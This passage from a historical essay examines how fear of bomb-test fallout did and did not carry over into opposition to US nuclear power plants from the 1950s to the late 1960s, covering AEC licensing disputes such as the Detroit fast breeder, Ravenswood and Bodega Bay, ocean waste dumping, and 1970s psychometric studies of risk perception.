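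At hearings in January and February 1955, members of the Joint Committee also frequently urged the AEC to keep its procedures simple and process licences quickly. The AEC published its fallout report during the same weeks, and the first wave of alarm over fallout was less than a year old. If that alarm had made Congress anxious about power plants, members would probably have called for caution at these hearings instead of speed.

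Congress insisted on stricter regulation in one case. In May 1954 Strauss told the Joint Committee in closed session that licensing individual reactor operators would burden the AEC and that plant managers should answer for their own staff. Two Republicans, Representative Carl Hinshaw and Senator John Bricker, objected. Hinshaw thought it "rather a dangerous thing" to let people run reactors before the AEC had tested their knowledge, and Bricker said that "pulling the wrong lever" could concern a whole community. Strauss gave in. The following year he thought about asking Congress to reconsider, but Price advised against it, noting that the rule would at first affect only four people, at a research reactor in North Carolina.

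In this exchange, Hinshaw and Bricker seem simply to have thought that a dangerous machine needed a qualified operator. The exchange is useful evidence because none of the usual political explanations fits it. Both belonged to the president's party and had no quarrel with private power companies. They spoke two months after Bravo, but in private, where there were no votes to win, and their argument was about human error in a power plant.

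### The Detroit reactor

The hardest test of review came in 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie. A fast breeder uses fast neutrons to sustain the chain reaction and is meant to produce more fissionable material than it consumes. The experimental reactor that had partly melted in Idaho was also a fast breeder.

According to notes by Touran (2019), a nuclear engineer, on *Atoms for Peace and War*, the official history of the AEC in the Eisenhower years, the ACRS warned the general manager that the Idaho accident needed more study before the Lake Erie project went ahead. The AEC granted the permit because it worried that a delay would hold back its programme of demonstration reactors, and it kept the ACRS's report to itself. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, told the governor of Michigan about the problem,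 but the AEC still did not want to release the report. Anderson was so angry that he suggested Congress consider taking licensing and regulation away from the AEC.

The experts' caution was real. The ACRS gave a technical reason for its doubts, and nothing suggests that it cared about elections or feared a lawsuit. But it could only advise, and the AEC did not act on its warning because the other commissioners outvoted Thomas Murray, the only one who agreed with it. The warning had political force only because Anderson and others outside the agency took it up.

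Anderson and Strauss detested each other, and Democrats on the Joint Committee had been fighting the AEC over whether the government or private companies should build nuclear plants. In 1956 Holifield and Senator Albert Gore introduced a bill to have the AEC build six pilot plants, each of a different design. Strauss insisted that private industry was already doing more than anyone had expected. Congress narrowly defeated the bill, and according to Touran, Anderson came to suspect that Strauss was protecting friends with interests in fossil fuels. Murray also had a grievance against Strauss, whom he had fought in 1954 over the chairman's powers.

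However, the Democrats who attacked the permit had helped create the hurry that led to it, because they wanted more reactors sooner. Gore and Holifield's supporters argued that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and Murray had warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race". Walker and Wellock find that the Joint Committee's impatience put the AEC under heavy pressure to show results, which must have made it harder to turn down one of the few companies willing to build.

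Party rivalry explains why the dispute became so bitter, and probably why it became public. Anderson's objection may still have been sincere, since he could want nuclear power quickly and also think it wrong to hide an expert warning from the state where the plant would be built.

A comparison with New York suggests that the public's fear of radiation did not determine which reactors met opposition. In May 1956 the AEC gave Consolidated Edison a permit to build a reactor at Indian Point, about 24 miles from the center of New York City. The Lake Erie plant was farther from Detroit, a much smaller city. If that fear had driven the opposition, Indian Point should have drawn more of it, but it set off no comparable fight. Indian Point used pressurised water, the best-tested design, and there was no suppressed warning about it for the AEC's opponents to use.

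In September 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price. It required reactor owners to carry the private insurance then available, about $60 million, and committed the government to cover up to $500 million more. Claims could not exceed the total of about $560 million, which was 8 percent of the $7 billion estimated in the worst-accident study. The Act also made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on reactor applications, and required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application. The insurance provisions met the industry's demand, and the other provisions corrected what had gone wrong with the Lake Erie permit.

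### Where fallout came into it

Bomb tests were not prominent among the reasons people gave when they argued about reactor safety in 1956 and 1957. The ACRS cited the Idaho accident, Commissioner Vance cited the cost of delay, McCune cited the lack of insurance, and Anderson cited the secrecy. Each had sufficient motive apart from fear of fallout. The best evidence of a direct link between that fear and reactor review is the National Academy of Sciences' June 1956 advice on sealing reactors near populated areas, but the AEC's staff replied that the country already required this.

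The public also had little opportunity to influence individual reviews. In 1956 the AEC opened a room in Washington where people could read licence applications, but it treated its staff's safety analyses and the ACRS's reports as internal documents and met applicants in private. People seldom knew enough to object until the AEC had issued a permit, and they then had thirty days to ask for a hearing. Even the Joint Committee did not routinely see the recommendations. Because ordinary people could not watch the process before the 1957 reforms, it is hard to see how they could have sustained it.

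Fallout may still have mattered by damaging the AEC's reputation. According to Touran's notes, the agency lost public confidence during the 1956 campaign, when fallout was an issue, in the same months as the Lake Erie dispute. Anderson and Holifield were active in both controversies and made much the same complaint in each, that the AEC was judging the dangers of its own programme and withholding unwelcome facts. Holifield's phrase "play it down" was about fallout, but it could also have described the handling of the ACRS's report. The fallout dispute probably made members of Congress less willing to believe the AEC about reactors, and so made the 1957 reforms easier to pass. But this is an inference from who was involved and when, and the Lake Erie permit gave Anderson enough reason to demand reform even without the fallout dispute.

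The AEC's 1962 site criteria drew more clearly on an idea that the fallout dispute had made familiar. The AEC's staff had two reasons for keeping reactors away from large towns. One was that an accident worse than the "credible" one might happen, and nobody could evacuate a large city in time. The other was that they wanted the total dose from an accident, added up over everyone exposed, to be low compared with what would be reasonable for the whole population. Geneticists had estimated the harm from fallout by adding up small doses across a population, and Pauling had used this method to arrive at his thousands of deaths. The staff had not yet worked out how to apply the idea to reactors and left the details for further study.

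## How fear of fallout reached nuclear power plants

In the late 1950s, many Americans thought fallout was dangerous but did not mind the idea of living near a nuclear power station. Widespread protest over the peaceful uses of atomic energy began only in 1959, when people in several coastal states objected to the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. Campaigns against reactors in New York and California followed in the early 1960s.

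### Early opinion of nuclear power

Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, the sequel to his book with Mazuzan, gives the results of the few early polls on nuclear power.

| Date | People asked | Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1956 | General public | A nuclear plant in their community | 69% had "no fear" | 20% expressed apprehension |
| Spring 1960 | National, by telephone | "Atomic power should be used to produce electricity" | 64% | 6% |
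| About 1960 | Region of Indian Point, New York | The plant under construction there | 63% thought it a "good idea" | 12% "felt any reservations" |
| 1965 | Buchanan, New York, where Indian Point was running | Nuclear power | 60.5% | 3% |
| 1965 | Philadelphia | Nuclear power | 60% | 4.5% |
| 1965 | Atlanta | Nuclear power | 45.3% | 7.7% |

Fear of fallout did not automatically extend to reactors. In one poll, 69 percent of Americans reported no fear of a local plant. Fifteen months later, 52 percent called fallout a "real danger". Those figures add up to 121 percent, so unless opinion changed sharply between the two polls, at least a fifth of Americans held both views.

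Each poll has weaknesses. Consolidated Edison, which was building Indian Point, paid for the survey there. In the 1960 telephone poll, 30 percent gave neither answer, and people could want atomic electricity without wanting to live beside a reactor. Philadelphia had no plant, yet support there was within half a point of support in Buchanan, which weakens the claim in the trade journal Nuclear News that the 1965 results proved "familiarity breeds confidence". Philadelphia had received public information programmes and Atlanta had not, which may explain the gap between them, though the cities also differed in other ways. Outside Atlanta, however, support was 60 percent or more in every poll from 1956 to 1965, a period that included the peak of alarm over fallout.

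Most of the press was just as friendly. Walt Disney's film *Our Friend the Atom* reached a large audience in 1956. Two years later *National Geographic* admitted that nuclear energy was expensive and could be hazardous, but promised "a vastly different and better tomorrow". The industry assumed it would have no serious trouble winning public acceptance.

### Radioactive waste in the sea

The Navy began dumping packaged waste from AEC facilities in the ocean in 1946. Much of it was low-level waste, such as contaminated gloves, broken glassware and the carcasses of laboratory animals. *Radioactive Waste Disposal*, a chapter of Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, puts the total by 1960 at about 47,000 drums and concrete boxes, divided almost equally between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The AEC estimated that a package held 50 to 200 millicuries on average, which would make roughly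 2,000 to 9,000 curies in all. It admitted its figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.

For more than a decade, hardly anyone objected to dumping radioactive waste at sea. In July 1957, two drums of radioactive sodium stayed afloat until naval aircraft strafed them. James Reston wrote in the New York Times that careless disposal could be "as damaging to a community as fall-out from a nuclear weapon". Newsweek in 1957 and the Saturday Evening Post in 1958 described a company's dumping of waste in shallow water near Boston, apparently with little public reaction.

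Congress took up radioactive waste partly because of fallout. At the 1957 hearings, several witnesses said that waste would become a more serious danger than fallout from tests, which increased the Joint Committee's interest. When Holifield opened hearings on waste in January 1959, he hoped that it would not take incidents like the contamination of the Lucky Dragon to draw public attention to the problem. These hearings also attracted little notice.

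The protests began after 29 May 1959, when an AEC hearing examiner approved a Houston company's plan to dump drums of radioactive waste in the Gulf of Mexico, 150 miles from the Texas coast and 6,000 feet down. The waste would contain no more than 240 curies over two years. By the AEC's average figures, that was about a tenth or less of what already lay in the Atlantic and Pacific. Texas counties, the city of Corpus Christi and a group of sportsmen's clubs argued that the drums might burst and that nobody knew enough about the effects on marine life. Members of Congress from Texas supported them, and the Louisiana legislature and the Mexican government also objected.

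Three weeks later, at the AEC's request, the National Academy of Sciences published a report naming 28 places in coastal waters where dumping might be safe. One was two miles from Florida. The Academy called for a detailed study of any site before use, but people on the coast were already alarmed. A Fourth of July celebration on an Oregon beach ended abruptly when a hoax drum marked as AEC waste washed ashore.

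In New Britain, Connecticut, more than three thousand people signed a petition against a trucking company's plan to store waste in the city. Residents of Cape Cod wanted the Public Health Service to take over responsibility for waste, much as the surgeon general's advisers had proposed for radiation safety in general.

The AEC eventually let the Houston company collect waste but not dump it in the Gulf, mainly because the State Department feared damage to relations with Mexico. In June 1960 the AEC stopped issuing new licences for sea disposal, at least for the time being. Its chairman, McCone, had said there was little reason to press for ocean sites against strong public objection, even if the objections came from "emotional fears". The AEC also gave up little by stopping, since sea disposal cost as much as $48.75 a drum and burial on land cost the agency $5.15. The people of New Britain,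 who opposed storage on land, lost their case in 1961.

Mazuzan and Walker think it "hardly coincidental" that the protests came during the fallout debate of 1959. In their view, fallout had made people aware of radiation and less willing to believe the AEC. They also allow for a feeling that the sea was special, and quote the writer E. B. White: "The sea doesn't belong to the Atomic Energy Commission, it belongs to me." The timing supports them, because dumping had gone on for thirteen years before it became a scandal. But the Houston application had also brought dumping to a new coast and given local opponents a formal hearing, and the Academy's report had named places close to popular beaches. Fear of fallout probably made people more willing to object once they faced a specific plan.

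### Ravenswood

On 10 December 1962 Consolidated Edison asked the AEC for permission to build the world's largest power reactor on the East River in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. The plant, Ravenswood, would produce 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The company wanted it in the city because underground transmission lines cost about $3 million a mile. A nuclear plant would also avoid the smoke from burning coal or oil and the risk of losing its fuel supply to a coal strike.

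By the AEC's sample calculation for site distances, a reactor of this size should have been at least 21.5 miles from the nearest sizeable town. About five million people lived or worked within five miles of Ravenswood. Consolidated Edison relied on the containment building to compensate for the shorter distance. The company proposed a concrete dome with two steel shells inside, two feet apart. Pumps would keep the space between the shells below atmospheric pressure and send any radioactive gas that leaked into it back inside.

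On the night of 19 February 1963, 250 to 300 people came through sleet and snow to a Queens church for a meeting about the plant. Robert Beardsly, a biology professor at Manhattan College, told them that no dose of radiation was safe, an argument familiar from the fallout dispute. He helped organise the Scientists' Committee for Radiation Information, which published reports on nuclear energy and eventually opposed the site.

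Most people who wrote to the AEC argued only that a nuclear plant did not belong in a city, and few opposed nuclear power elsewhere. David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the Joint Committee in April that he "would not dream of living" in Queens with a large atomic plant there. The AEC had kept reactors away from people in his time, and he doubted that engineers had since learned enough to change the policy. Fallout had little to do with his reasoning. In June the City Council heard 59 witnesses on a bill to ban industrial reactors from the city. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman since 1961, suggested in a statement to the hearing that only the federal government could decide.

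Harland Forbes, Consolidated Edison's chairman, did not take the opposition very seriously. He called some of the questions about genetic effects "rather silly" and told the Joint Committee that the public now accepted nuclear plants as it would any other plant.

The AEC's staff came to view the Ravenswood site unfavorably for technical reasons. A computer study indicated that a major accident could expose people to more radiation than the site criteria allowed, even if every safety system worked as planned. The company would have to guarantee practically no release at such a site, and the staff did not see how the company could prove that. The ACRS subcommittee on Ravenswood started with an open mind, but its chairman called the site "lousy", and members came to think that even a very small release might be intolerable there.

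Consolidated Edison withdrew the application on 3 January 1964, saying that it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. A member of the ACRS pointed out that this contradicted the company's earlier argument that it needed a plant in the city to avoid the cost of long transmission lines. Walker concludes that the reviewers' doubts were a major factor in the decision, and perhaps the deciding one.

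A later case suggests that the staff would have resisted Ravenswood even without protests. In 1965 Boston Edison wanted to build a 600-megawatt reactor at Weymouth, nine miles from the centre of Boston. A million people lived within ten miles. The company's president reported no apparent opposition at its public meetings and said that some people wanted the reactor in their community. He had an interest in saying so, but Walker mentions no protest there. In January 1966 the AEC's head of reactor licensing still told the company that the staff would not approve the site until engineers had more experience with the safety systems. The company moved the plant to Plymouth.

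AEC officials sometimes argued for looser rules out of concern for public opinion. In 1965 the staff wanted a stated policy of excluding reactors from large cities. The division that developed reactors objected that a ban would harm "the over-all public image of the safety of nuclear reactors". The commissioners, who also feared that a ban would slow the growth of nuclear power, did not adopt one. The staff instead applied an informal limit, opposing any large reactor at a site with more people nearby than Indian Point.

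### Bodega Bay

In 1958 the Pacific Gas and Electric Company announced that it would build a power station on Bodega Head, a rocky headland about fifty miles north-west of San Francisco. Three years later it confirmed that the plant would be nuclear. At first, opponents wanted to protect the scenery, the fishing industry and marine research. Rose Gaffney, a 76-year-old landowner, gave the state's Public Utilities Commission a long slide show on the headland's history and wildlife. David Pesonen, a former conservation editor of the Sierra Club who led the campaign, later said, "We didn't know much about radiation at the beginning. Our concern was scenery."

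After the state commission approved the company's use of the land, the campaigners turned to the AEC. The AEC had no power to consider scenery, so the campaigners argued about safety. The San Andreas fault, which had caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, ran past the headland. The reactor would be 1,000 feet from the edge of the fault zone by Pesonen's measurement, but the AEC advised a distance of at least a quarter of a mile, or 1,320 feet. The campaigners feared that an earthquake would disable the safety systems and let radioactive material escape.

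The review itself was therefore part of the reason opponents of the Bodega Bay plant emphasized radiation. People who disliked the plant for other reasons had to make their case in terms the AEC could consider. A historian who read only the opponents' submissions to the AEC would overestimate how many of them feared radiation from the start.

They also borrowed directly from the fallout controversy. On Memorial Day 1963, 250 to 350 people released 1,500 balloons from the headland. Each carried a message that the balloon could represent "a radioactive molecule of strontium 90 or iodine 131". Both isotopes were familiar from the arguments over bomb tests.

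The decision depended on geology. In April 1963 Pierre Saint-Amand, a seismologist whom Pesonen had consulted, inspected the hole the company was digging for the reactor and thought he saw a major fault. He published his findings in August. A few days later a geologist from the U.S. Geological Survey and one of the company's own consultants found a fault that ran into the bedrock, although it was not clear whether it was active. Survey geologists thought an earthquake could shift the ground under the reactor by up to three feet, but considered this unlikely.

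The company redesigned the plant to stand on a bed of special sand, with three feet of space between the reactor's walls and the sides of the hole. In October 1964 the ACRS accepted the design, but the AEC's staff rejected it because nobody could test it. The staff wrote that a large reactor should not be "a pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles". The governor of California opposed the plant too. The company withdrew a few days after the two reports appeared, having spent $4 million and dug a hole 73 feet deep.

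Nobody can measure how much the protest contributed. Secretary of the Interior Stewart Udall, whose department included the Geological Survey, wrote to the AEC in May 1963 calling for a thorough investigation, partly because of the campaigners' appeals. But the AEC was already consulting the Survey, and Survey officials conceded that his letter asked for nothing new. The AEC also had reasons to approve the plant. The Joint Committee was complaining about slow progress, and agency officials had cited Bodega Bay as a sign that their programme was working. Walker judges that public objections mattered to the outcome because the experts disagreed. The doubts came from the Survey, but the campaign probably made it harder for the staff to resolve them in the company's favour.

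### What fallout contributed

Walker holds that awareness of radiation from the fallout debate "fueled the first grass-roots protests against nuclear power". He says opponents of both plants pointed out similarities between fallout and the hazards of reactors. Beardsly's speech and the balloons are good examples. In his detailed accounts of the two disputes, however, Walker devotes far more space to population and earthquakes.

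The nuclear industry believed that the association with bombs was hurting it. In June 1963 the trade journal Nucleonics Week complained of misleading comparisons between power plants, bombs and fallout. When Los Angeles planned a reactor at Malibu, the actress Angela Lansbury called "atomic energy" the most "horror-packed words in the English language". The AEC renamed the "hazards summary report" that companies submitted as the "safety analysis report", and replaced the term "maximum credible accident" with "design basis accident". In 1965 the president of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, proposed a friendly symbol called "Able Atom", which he thought would improve on the radiation warning sign.

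Distrust of the AEC is a plausible link between fear of fallout and fear of nuclear power, but the evidence for it is stronger on waste than on reactors. Pesonen wrote in 1962 that citizens could not look to the AEC for protection because it was committed to building the Bodega Bay plant. His complaint was about the AEC's promotion of reactors, and he could have made it even if no bomb had ever been tested. His distrust also eased after the AEC staff rejected the site. He apologised to Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, for his "harsh words" and praised the staff's performance as "in the best tradition of the public trust".

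Some people who had worked on fallout moved on to reactors. The St. Louis committee that ran the Baby Tooth Survey, and the organisations that succeeded it, regularly questioned the benefits of nuclear power. Sheldon Novick, who had worked with the group for years, published *The Careless Atom*, a critical book about reactors, in 1969. His publisher advertised it with the line "The Hiroshima bomb is alive-and ticking-in Indian Point", a claim that was not in the book. Other opponents had different backgrounds. Pesonen came from the conservation movement, and the Queens campaign began with a council of local civic and religious groups. Leo Goodman, a union official who became one of the AEC's most persistent critics, had been fighting it since a 1949 clash over housing for atomic workers.

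In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart traces public attitudes much further back. He argues that people had formed powerful images of atomic energy decades before the first bomb, including strange rays that transform the body, the mad scientist who threatens the world and the shining city of the future. These images drew on much older myths. On this view, fallout revived ideas that people could attach to anything atomic, rather than creating the fear of reactors. This helps to explain why so many people confused reactors with bombs, and why they could find atomic energy both wonderful and frightening. Such old images cannot by themselves explain why protest came in 1959 and the early 1960s, when most people in 1956 had said they did not fear a local plant. The fallout controversy fits the timing better, and the two explanations are compatible.

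### The reactor orders of 1966 and 1967

Electricity companies ordered few reactors between 1963 and 1966, then rushed to buy them. In 1967 Philip Sporn, the former head of a large power company, called this rush the "great bandwagon market".

The main reason was price. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. It expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and over the next three years the two companies sold twelve plants this way and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Power companies were also linking their networks, so they could build bigger plants and sell the surplus to their neighbours. Designs grew to 1,000 megawatts before anyone had operated a reactor much larger than 200.

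Public worry about the environment helped nuclear power at this point. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1963, and coal-fired power stations were an obvious target for anyone who wanted cleaner air. Companies increasingly saw reactors as a way to avoid the cost of pollution controls.

The reactor orders do not measure public opinion, since the companies' customers had no say in them. But the companies' managers were cautious and had seen two prominent projects fail, so they would probably have bought fewer reactors if they had expected every community to resist as Queens had. Fear of fallout was widespread enough in the late 1950s to worry presidents, but it did not stop a boom in nuclear power a few years later.

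Opposition to nuclear plants grew along with the industry, which also makes it harder to argue that fear passed straight from bombs to reactors. If it had, opposition should have been strongest around 1960 and weakened after the test ban treaty of 1963. Between 1966 and 1968 people objected to new plants in New York, Minnesota, Maryland, Florida and Vermont, mostly over local concerns. In March 1969 the AEC's director of public information thought that the agency's "biggest problem" was thermal pollution, the warm water that plants discharge into rivers and bays, which has nothing to do with radiation.

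People still worried about small doses, but the worry seems to have remained diffuse until a company proposed a reactor nearby, when opponents could add it to their other objections. In a March 1969 article, Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan warned that radioactive material would escape from ordinary, accident-free plants in a "slow, but deadly, seepage". Hogan had first become alarmed in 1963, during the Ravenswood dispute, when she read an article by Lilienthal in McCall's, the magazine that had earlier told parents that radioactivity was poisoning their children.

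## Measuring dread of nuclear power and of AI

Polls from the 1950s show roughly how many Americans worried about fallout or about living near a reactor, but not what worried them about either. They also don't show why so much of the worry was about fallout, when medical X-rays gave the average person about thirty times the dose. In the 1970s psychologists began to measure what makes people fear a hazard, and people rated nuclear power as more frightening than almost anything else they were asked about. Some researchers now assume that people fear AI in much the same way, though on weaker evidence.

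### How people rated hazards

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used economic data to estimate how much risk society would accept. He assumed that trial and error had already produced roughly the right balance between risks and benefits, so existing risks showed what people found acceptable. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report two of his conclusions in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. The first is that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as useful could be eight times as dangerous. The second is that, for the same benefit, the public will accept about 1,000 times more risk from something voluntary, such as skiing, than from something involuntary, such as food preservatives. Sturtevant had objected that nobody chose to be exposed to fallout, and Starr's second conclusion estimates how much that lack of choice matters to the public.

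Starr's assumption is weak wherever people cannot refuse a risk. By his reasoning, the strontium-90 in American milk in 1958 was acceptable because people were drinking it. Slovic and his colleagues, psychologists at a research firm in Oregon, asked people directly. For their first study, published in 1978, they had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies, ranging from nuclear power and handguns to bicycles and home appliances. The researchers also collected ratings from college students, experts, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional association.

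*Rating the Risks*, published by the group in 1979, describes the procedure. Participants ranked the 30 items from least to most risky. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant an item was twenty times as risky as the lowest. The researchers urged participants to compare their scores and adjust them until they believed the numbers were right.

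Participants also gave a number for how much each risk should change. A number above 1 meant that society should take serious action, such as legislation, to reduce the risk, while a number below 1 meant that the risk could grow before society needed to act.

Finally, they rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people face the risk voluntarily, how soon it takes effect, how well the people exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, whether people can control it, how familiar it is, whether it can kill many people at once, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

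In the 1978 study, people judged most current risks to be too high, and how risky they thought an activity was had little relation to how useful they thought it was. But when the researchers adjusted each risk to the level people would accept, more useful activities had higher acceptable risks. This supports Starr's view of benefits but not his view that choice matters more than anything else, because familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to influence what people would accept.

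### Where nuclear power came

The table gives the rank of some of the 30 items in each group, with 1 as the most risky.

| Item | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

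The experts' risk scores followed yearly deaths so closely that the researchers thought the experts simply meant deaths when they said risk. Laypeople had other things in mind when they judged risk, and their scores followed the death statistics only moderately. Ignorance was not the main reason, because their estimates of yearly deaths were fairly close to the technical ones.

Respondents associated nuclear power with disaster. The researchers asked them to estimate the deaths in an average year and then how many times worse a disastrous year would be. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year with 100 reactors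 running.

The public's estimates seem less extreme when compared with the AEC's own studies. Government scientists had calculated 45,000 deaths in the 1965 update of the AEC's worst-accident study, so an expectation of 10,000 was within the range they had once considered. The figure of 3,300 also included only deaths soon after the accident, while respondents had no reason to leave out later deaths from cancer. But an expectation of 100,000 deaths was well above the figures in either study.

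On the nine scales, nuclear power scored at or near the extreme for every undesirable trait. People thought its risks were involuntary, delayed, poorly known, uncontrollable, unfamiliar, catastrophic, dreaded and fatal. They rated X-rays as more voluntary, more familiar, less dreaded and less likely to kill, so radiation as such was not what frightened them. A doctor offers an X-ray to one patient, who expects to benefit and can refuse. The AEC often compared fallout with X-rays, brick houses and cosmic rays, which may have reassured so few people because it compared only doses, and people were judging more than the dose.

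### Two factors

The nine scales form 36 pairs, and ratings on many of these pairs moved together. For example, people usually rated risks they considered voluntary as well known and controllable too. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying dimensions that would account for such patterns. From the correlations between the scales, it finds the weighted combination of scales that captures as much as possible of the variation between hazards. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and rotates the two so that each scale is associated mostly with one. Each hazard's scores on the two combinations give its position on a map.

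The two dimensions were how much dread a risk evokes and how poorly people think it is understood. The same two appeared in all four groups, and again when the researchers used more hazards and 18 characteristics instead of nine. Several studies also found a third dimension, the number of people exposed. The dread dimension is broader than the single scale of that name. In the larger study, a high score on it meant people thought a hazard was uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal, unfair in whom it affected, hard to reduce, growing, and able to cause a global catastrophe or harm future generations.

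On this larger map, reactor accidents, radioactive waste and fallout from nuclear weapons all lay in the region of high dread and poor understanding, along with DNA technology. Bicycles and power mowers lay in the opposite corner.

The dread score best predicted what people wanted done about a hazard. The higher a hazard scored, the riskier people thought it was, and the more they wanted its risk reduced and strictly regulated. Slovic (1987) concluded in *Perception of risk* that safety regulators need to understand how people think about risk, or well-meant policies may fail.

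This is the best evidence that dread and the demand for regulation go together, but it covers only opinions on a questionnaire. It does not show that officials respond to the demand or that dread comes first. Someone who expects a reactor accident to kill 100,000 people has a reason both to dread reactors and to want strict rules for them, even without any gut feeling.

Similar scores for fallout and reactors also do not show that fear of one caused fear of the other. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky instead asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, without telling them which traits to consider. People judged homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales were very different. Johnson and Tversky suggested that fear spreads between hazards that people see as similar. After somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, people worried about other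 over-the-counter medicines but not about foods, which a poisoner could have reached just as easily. Johnson and Tversky speculated that the resemblance between nuclear power and nuclear war might drive much of the argument over reactors.

That would help to explain how worry about bombs could spread to power stations. But Slovic and colleagues also cite a study in which people judged nuclear power quite similar to ordinary electric power, perhaps because both produce electricity. Americans could have made either comparison in 1956, when 69 percent said they had no fear of a local nuclear plant, perhaps because most of them still thought of it as a power station.

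### Accidents as warnings

The two factors may also explain why some accidents with few victims have large political effects. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, and scientists expected few if any later cancers. It still led to stricter regulation and higher costs for the whole industry.

Slovic and colleagues proposed that people treat an accident as information, so it matters beyond its death toll if it suggests that a hazard is poorly understood and that worse may follow. They tested this by asking 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. Some gave little new information, such as a bus skidding off an icy road and killing 27 people or a meteorite hitting a stadium and killing 4,000. Others suggested that something had gone wrong with a whole technology, such as a partial reactor meltdown that killed one person or a fault in a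 new car's steering that killed three.

How much suffering the women attributed to an accident depended on how many people it killed. How worried they would be depended on how informative the accident was, not on the number of deaths. The same was true of how widely they thought people should know about it and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another. The sample is too small to say much about the size of the effect.

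In a larger test, 78 students rated 30 hazards from the map on how far an accident that killed one or two people would be a warning signal for society. The ratings correlated 0.58 with the dread factor and 0.71 with the unfamiliarity factor, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Because the two factors are nearly independent, the squares of these correlations can be added (0.34 + 0.50 = 0.84), so together the factors account for about 84 percent of the differences between hazards in the signal ratings.

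Castle Bravo fits this account well, though nobody in 1954 was using these scales. Only one member of the Lucky Dragon's crew died, fewer than in many shipwrecks, but the boat was so far from the explosion that people realized a bomb they could not see could endanger them.

### What the averages hide

The strongest results come from average scores across groups of people, and the results for individuals are much weaker. Slovic and colleagues checked this by reanalyzing ratings from 95 laypeople. The table shows how closely each item in the left-hand column correlated with the perceived risk of a hazard. The correlations for averages test whether the hazards people dread most are also the ones they think riskiest, while those for individuals test whether people with a greater dread of nuclear power also think it riskier.

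| Rating | Average scores, across 30 hazards | Individuals, mean for the 30 hazards | Individuals, nuclear power | Individuals, bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Can kill many at once | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Voluntary | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Wish to reduce the risk | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

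Among individuals, dread accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences in how risky people thought nuclear power was (the correlation of 0.24, squared). Even if the 95 people had been a random sample, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.42. People who thought nuclear power was riskier wanted more done to reduce the risk, and this accounts for about a third of the differences in how much people wanted done.

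There are innocent reasons for the drop. Careless answers average out over a group but not within one person's ratings, and some people avoid the ends of any scale. If everyone dreaded nuclear power equally, dread could not explain why some thought it riskier than others did, even if it was why they were all afraid. In 1982, Gardner and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. They found many of the same relationships among individuals that Slovic's group had found across hazards.

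Across the 30 hazards, voluntariness had almost no relation to perceived risk, although Starr had made it the main influence and critics of fallout had relied on it. It probably affects which risks people think others have a right to impose on them more than how large they think those risks are.

The samples were also narrow. Members of a civic organisation, their spouses, students and businesspeople do not represent the whole country, and the Active Club ranked nuclear power seven places lower than the League and the students did. Repeating the larger study in 1987 gave similar results, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but this does not show that the participants were typical.

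The group collected its ratings more than twenty years after Bravo, and after years of dispute over power plants. Reactors were newer and less familiar in the 1950s than in 1978, so they should have rated at least as badly on the group's scales. Yet most people in the polls of the time approved of them. Evidently, people did not dread a hazard just because it had the traits of a dreaded one; they also had to believe a disaster could happen. Most Americans in 1956 had been told to expect cheap electricity.

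The researchers chose the scales, which may have suggested concerns that people would not have raised themselves. When surveys let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, although people readily rate hazards on that trait when asked. None of the nine scales covered trust in the authorities, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in the AEC because the dispute over fallout was partly about whether the agency was telling the truth.

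Critics made a similar point at the time. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that studies of this kind ignored the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas went further and claimed that disputes over risk were really about whether institutions were legitimate and shared hazards and benefits fairly. Slovic and colleagues replied that understanding how people think about risk can inform policy without settling everything. This is a reasonable defence, but the critics could accept it and still say that the questionnaires had missed the main issue.

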